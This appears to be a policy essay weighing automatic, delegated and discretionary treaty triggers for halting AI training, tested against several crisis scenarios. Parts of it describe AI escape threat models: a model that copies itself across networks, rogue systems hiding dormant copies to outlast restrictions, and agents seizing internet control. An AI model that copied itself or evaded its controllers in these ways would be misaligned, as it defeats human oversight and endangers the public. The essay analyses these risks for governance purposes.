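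Forecasters who think little time is left point to AI's growing role in AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recently estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues drew on this estimate in November and now think that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Mowshowitz reported the same month that the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months (2026, *Quickly, There’s No Time*). In September, Amodei warned that, without more work on safeguards, large groups of AI agents could become able to seize control of the internet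 within six to twelve months (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*).

Others expect a slower process. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think people will most likely lose control gradually, as models gain influence over social and economic decisions. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), warns that there might be no "clear, dramatic moment" when people lose the ability to decide for themselves. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) dates the near-complete automation of AI research about five years after the November forecast dates its own milestone. The note also criticised the forecasting model Lifland's group uses, because changing one of its 33 parameters could move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2049.

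The METR note dates from February, before METR's estimate of the speed-up, so the newer evidence favours the faster forecasts. But some of the same forecasters have overestimated the pace of progress before. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had reached about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in AI 2027, their group's scenario of rapid development. They later revised that figure to about 75 per cent.

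The two camps are partly answering different questions. Powerful systems could arrive in 2027 and people could still lose control of them over many months. Even AI 2027 spread the step from fully automated programming to superintelligence over a year, about sixteen times the oil agency's 23 days. A single incident could move much faster, and Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, notes that some could unfold more quickly than people can make decisions. A trigger may have to work during months of ambiguous signs, and then during a few hours when the danger is obvious.

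### A dangerous ability found overnight

At 2 a.m., automated tests show that a half-trained model can break into well-defended networks and copy itself to machines there, which it could not do a week earlier. The developer's night staff and any outside evaluators working in the building learn this first. Governments depend on their report to find out, and the treaty requires that report within 24 hours.

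An automatic trigger based on training compute would not fire, because the run is no larger than planned. One based on test scores would fire only if the agreed tests cover this ability. An official could act in either case, after spending a day repeating the test with advisers. A two-key rule would require convincing both the United States and China.

In the table, the report arrives on day 1 and developers have 48 hours to stop after an order, except under the oil agency's timetable, which has its own deadlines. The harm again has an illustrative 2 per cent chance of occurring each day.

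| Trigger | Training stops | Chance that the harm comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, no period for objections | Day 3 | 6% |
| Automatic, on the oil agency's timetable | Day 24 | 38% |
| Official who decides in one day | Day 4 | 8% |
| Two governments that agree in one day | Day 4 | 8% |
| Two governments that agree in 11 days | Day 14 | 25% |

The type of trigger matters less here than how the people who control it behave. An official who behaved as WHO's Directors-General did before 2026 could take months to act. Two governments that trusted the same evidence could act as quickly as the fastest official, but they would probably not have the same evidence. The developer's own government would learn more, and sooner, and its intelligence services might want such an ability for themselves.

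That government therefore gains from delay, and so does the developer, which could use the time to finish the run. A false alarm would help competitors. A company that had fallen behind could exaggerate a danger in its own model to halt the leaders' work. Having an independent institute repeat the test would catch most such attempts and might take only a day.

A halt would leave the half-trained model in existence, so the order should also require the developer to isolate it. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing a rogue system from eliminating the threat. He warns that an AI working against its controllers could hide dormant copies and return when the restrictions end. Letting a halt expire after six weeks could therefore be dangerous if the model had already escaped.

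### A steady climb past every mark

In this case, governments agree on four thresholds, such as a score on a test of AI research, and models pass all of them over the next eighteen months. Nothing terrible happens, and each new model is more useful than the one before. Developers see each result first, perhaps months before everyone else.

This is the case an automatic trigger handles best, because the clock starts when a model reaches the lowest mark, regardless of the political mood. Models could pass the higher marks only if governments had moved the marks or cancelled the halt. A procedural delay of a few weeks matters little. A score that doubles every three months, as the leading score on the TasteVal research test recently has, grows by only 19 per cent in 23 days. The greater risk is that governments will expect a model to reach a mark and raise the mark first. The treaty could make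 that as hard as cancelling a halt.

An official would have more trouble, since no single day brings decisive evidence and there is always a reason to wait for the next result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (Tkeshelashvili et al., 2026) offers a scale that could help. It runs from level 0, normal operation, to level 5, where controls have failed and corrective measures don't work. People can still correct the problem at level 3 but may be losing that ability at level 4, so an official should act at level 3.

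That level requires several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern. In the summer of 2026, models from four companies broke into real systems during tests. One expert could call this a consistent pattern, while another could object that none of the models was in real use. A treaty could require the official to publish a finding every three months, so that they would at least have to give reasons for putting off a decision.

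Governments that have to vote would be the slowest to act. Each mark that passes without harm makes the next look safer, while growing dependence on AI makes a halt more expensive. If the cost of a halt, *C*, doubles and the possible loss stays the same, the probability of harm needed to justify halting rises from 1 per cent to about 2. Risk also accumulates while votes are postponed. At a daily risk of 0.1 per cent, the chance of harm is 2 per cent over 23 days but 31 per cent over a year.

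The leading state and companies with AI products to sell gain from delaying a halt. A false alarm would benefit developers that are behind, and also one that has just finished its best model, because competitors could not train a better one during the halt.

Gruetzemacher would use automatic circuit-breakers for accidental loss of control, which he takes to include growing dependence on AI. He would have officials authorise increasingly severe steps against a system that resists its controllers, because an adversary adapts. This distinction supports an automatic trigger for the steady climb, although his circuit-breakers mainly shut down systems that are already running.

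### A leading state disputes the evidence

AI agents disrupt hospitals and electricity companies in six countries, and the traces lead to a model trained in a leading AI state. That state blames human hackers and refuses to share the developer's records. The victims learn of the damage first, but perhaps only that state and the developer can find the cause.

RAND explored a similar problem in four runs of a crisis exercise, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Participants played senior American security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They chose incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or somebody else. A vote would probably have to wait until governments agreed on who was responsible.

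An automatic trigger could depend only on the amount of damage, whatever its cause. The halt could then take legal effect within days of the victims' reports, but an ordinary cyberattack by people could also set it off, and a rival government could stage one. An official with delegated authority could treat the accused state's refusal to share records as grounds for a finding, which would make secrecy less useful to that state. Under a two-key rule, the accused state could refuse to approve the halt.

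In each design, training in the accused state stops only if that state complies or others can force it to. If that state were the United States and it refused, most AI computing capacity would still be available for training. The delay formula does not help here because it measures the length of a procedure whose result the state ignores. The states that did stop would fall further behind every week and soon have a reason to resume.

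The accused state gains from delay, but it could also sincerely suspect a trick, because its rivals would gain from a false alarm. Inspectors appointed in advance and records that the developer cannot alter would give it less reason to doubt the alarm and fewer excuses for delay.

The accused state could act through its own emergency system without giving in to its foreign accusers. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Beijing could use that plan to stop training at home while still rejecting an international finding. But if its officials had not declared an emergency, Beijing could cite that as evidence against the finding. Chatham House points out that international organisations can activate crisis protocols within their own mandates without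 waiting for states to agree. These organisations could warn other possible victims during the dispute, but they could not stop the training.

### When earlier consent is enough

Suppose a government signs the agreement in 2027 and its successor receives an order to halt in 2031. The new government may ask why an agreement it didn't sign should cost it billions. An automatic trigger depends almost entirely on the original signature, whereas a vote gives the new government a chance to consent again or refuse.

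Without prior consent, international bodies can suddenly take on powers during a crisis and justify them by necessity. Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, calls these moves "authority leaps". Such powers tend to become permanent. In the SARS outbreak of 2003, WHO issued travel warnings that its members had not authorised it to give. After the attacks of September 2001, the Security Council imposed general laws on all states and suspended the due process rights of some individuals.

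Some emergency powers do get cut back. *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*, Kreuder-Sonnen's summary of a related book in E-International Relations, argues that the outcome depends on which side can persuade others about whether the powers are proportionate. The Security Council's law-making lasted because terrorism still seemed a grave threat and the measures mainly limited states. But its blacklists of terror suspects harmed individuals who had no legal remedy, and the Council accepted limits on the lists after years of criticism and defeats in the EU's Court of Justice.

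A standby agreement would turn an authority leap into a power that states had granted and limited in advance. If states grant no such power, whoever is able to issue an order in an emergency may still write one in a hurry. The American order of June 2026 is a national example.

Later scholars have questioned how far advance rules can help. In *Emergency Politics After Globalization* (Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues, 2021), a published exchange, Markus Patberg accepts that such rules would give emergency powers clear limits and a better democratic basis. But courts often avoid restraining governments during a crisis, and the EU's Court of Justice largely deferred to the European Central Bank over its emergency measures. Kreuder-Sonnen and Jonathan White reply that well-designed rules would have to make judicial review effective. For AI, a review panel would need enough technical knowledge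 to question the official and the developers.

In the same exchange, Monika Heupel adds that states accepted the Security Council's law-making partly because the Council was lenient. It helped states carry out its 2004 resolution on weapons of mass destruction and did not punish those that deliberately failed to comply. An AI halt could not be enforced so leniently, because one large run that continued could defeat it. Acceptance of the Council's law-making is therefore weak evidence that states would accept a halt.

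In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane propose that a fragile democracy could authorise chosen states in advance to intervene with force if somebody violently overthrew its government. Such intervention would be even more intrusive than a halt. The contract would need conditions clear enough that states could not easily pretend they had not arisen. A legitimate government could revoke the contract at any time, but those who had seized power unlawfully could not.

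The comparison is imperfect because the fragile democracy agrees to receive help, while a state facing a halt agrees to a loss. That state is more like the ones that promise to intervene, which Buchanan and Keohane worry would break their promise when the time came.

Their approach still suggests that a state's earlier consent should count only if the state knew what could activate its duties and the most they could require of it, and had a fair chance to leave. A right to leave at any moment would not work for a halt, because the leading state could withdraw when it saw one coming. Requiring a year's notice and barring departure during a short halt would let states leave, but not in time to escape an emergency they could already see.

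Consent also weakens as technology changes. If training efficiency kept doubling every eight months, a fixed compute limit would be 64 times looser after four years. The government of 2031 could fairly say that its predecessor had agreed to something different. Asking members to reconfirm the thresholds every two years would partly answer that complaint, but each renewal would also give them a chance to weaken the agreement.

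### What later review adds

Reviewers who judge a halt by whether the danger turned out to be real would often blame officials for good decisions. If a halt is justified at a 1 per cent probability of danger and the estimates are sound, about 99 of every 100 halts ordered at that probability will turn out to be unnecessary. An official who expected punishment for every false alarm would wait too long. Reviewers should therefore ask whether the evidence available at the time supported the estimate and whether the official followed the procedure.

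In *The Preventive Use of Force*, Buchanan and Keohane propose that sceptical states question an intervention's supporters beforehand, and that an independent body with free access examine its effects afterwards. They would hold opponents of action to account as well as its proponents. Under such a rule, a government that blocked an AI halt by calling the evidence weak would later have to defend that claim. Without that rule, the official who idles data centres faces an inquiry, while a government that prevents a halt may face one only after a disaster.

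A successful halt can make it hard to judge whether it was justified, because nobody sees what the unfinished model would have done. Reviewers could partly address this by testing the saved model in isolation. They might confirm an ability found overnight, but they could not tell how dangerous another six months of training would have made the model.

Review can make a halt easier to accept by showing that the official's power has limits, and it can correct the criteria before the next halt, though it can't restore lost training time or undo a disaster. But a state that distrusted the official from the start would probably distrust the reviewers too, unless it had helped choose them.

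### The triggers against the three tests

The table compares the plain form of each trigger, without the additions of the combined design.

| Trigger | Speed | Openness to manipulation | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Very fast if the indicator captures the danger, because nobody has to take a new decision. It never starts if the indicator misses the danger. | High, because developers know the threshold and can often change the measurement without reducing the danger. | Strong at signing, because every state accepts the same rule. It weakens as technology changes what the number means. |
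| Delegated | Days with a confident official, who can act on dangers that nobody listed. Months with a cautious one, because ambiguous evidence always gives a reason to wait. | Medium, because gaming one number is not enough. Governments can still withhold evidence or threaten the official's job. | Depends on competence and published reasons, because states do not consent to each order. It is weak if a leading state considers the official biased. |
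| Discretionary | Hours when the leading states agree. No halt at all when one with a veto refuses. | High, because governments can slant the evidence and trade their votes for other concessions. | Strong among states that vote in favour, because they consent at the time. It is weak for those that have no vote but share the danger. |
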